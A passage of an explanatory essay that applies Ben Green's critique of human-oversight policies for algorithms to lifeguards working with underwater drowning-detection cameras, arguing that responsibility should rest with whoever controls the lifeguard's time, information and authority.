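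In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies can then make a faulty algorithm look acceptable while shifting responsibility from the institutions that chose it to the staff who use it. Green would instead require institutions to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

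Kennedys' experience supports part of this criticism. The firm writes that when a pool has underwater cameras, the lifeguard is "primarily exposed to potential criticism" after an incident. One reason is that operators usually have detailed written procedures and training records, so an investigator can easily find a rule that the lifeguard broke. Most lifeguards are young adults at college or university, and they may have to give their account under caution soon after seeing someone die. In two of the WIRH's cases, supervision was found inadequate even though the lifeguards were watching the pool, so having watched the water is not always a defence.

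Lowestoft fits Elish's description less well, because a lifeguard who deliberately blocks an alarm has real control over what happens and deserves some of the blame. A lifeguard has much less control when both they and the camera miss a motionless child in a crowd.

There is also a good case for keeping the human check. Green is mainly concerned with officials who review an algorithm's advice about complicated decisions, often without knowing whether it is right. A lifeguard, by contrast, can look at the water, call out to a swimmer and go in without anyone's permission. People in the chemical plant simulation judged nearly all warnings correctly when they had time to check them, even though most were false. At Kenwood High School, trained reviewers recognised within two minutes that there was no gun, but their check failed to protect the students because they could not stop someone else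 from reporting the cancelled alert.

The value of a lifeguard's check therefore depends on time, information and authority, and the operator controls all three. It is fair to hold a lifeguard to account for ignoring an alert if they had a colleague to cover the water, a map of the system's blind spots and permission to close the pool when the cameras fail. A lifeguard who is alone with 80 swimmers and has never learned where the cameras can't see provides a much weaker check. If that lifeguard misses a drowning, an investigation should start with the person who approved the rota.
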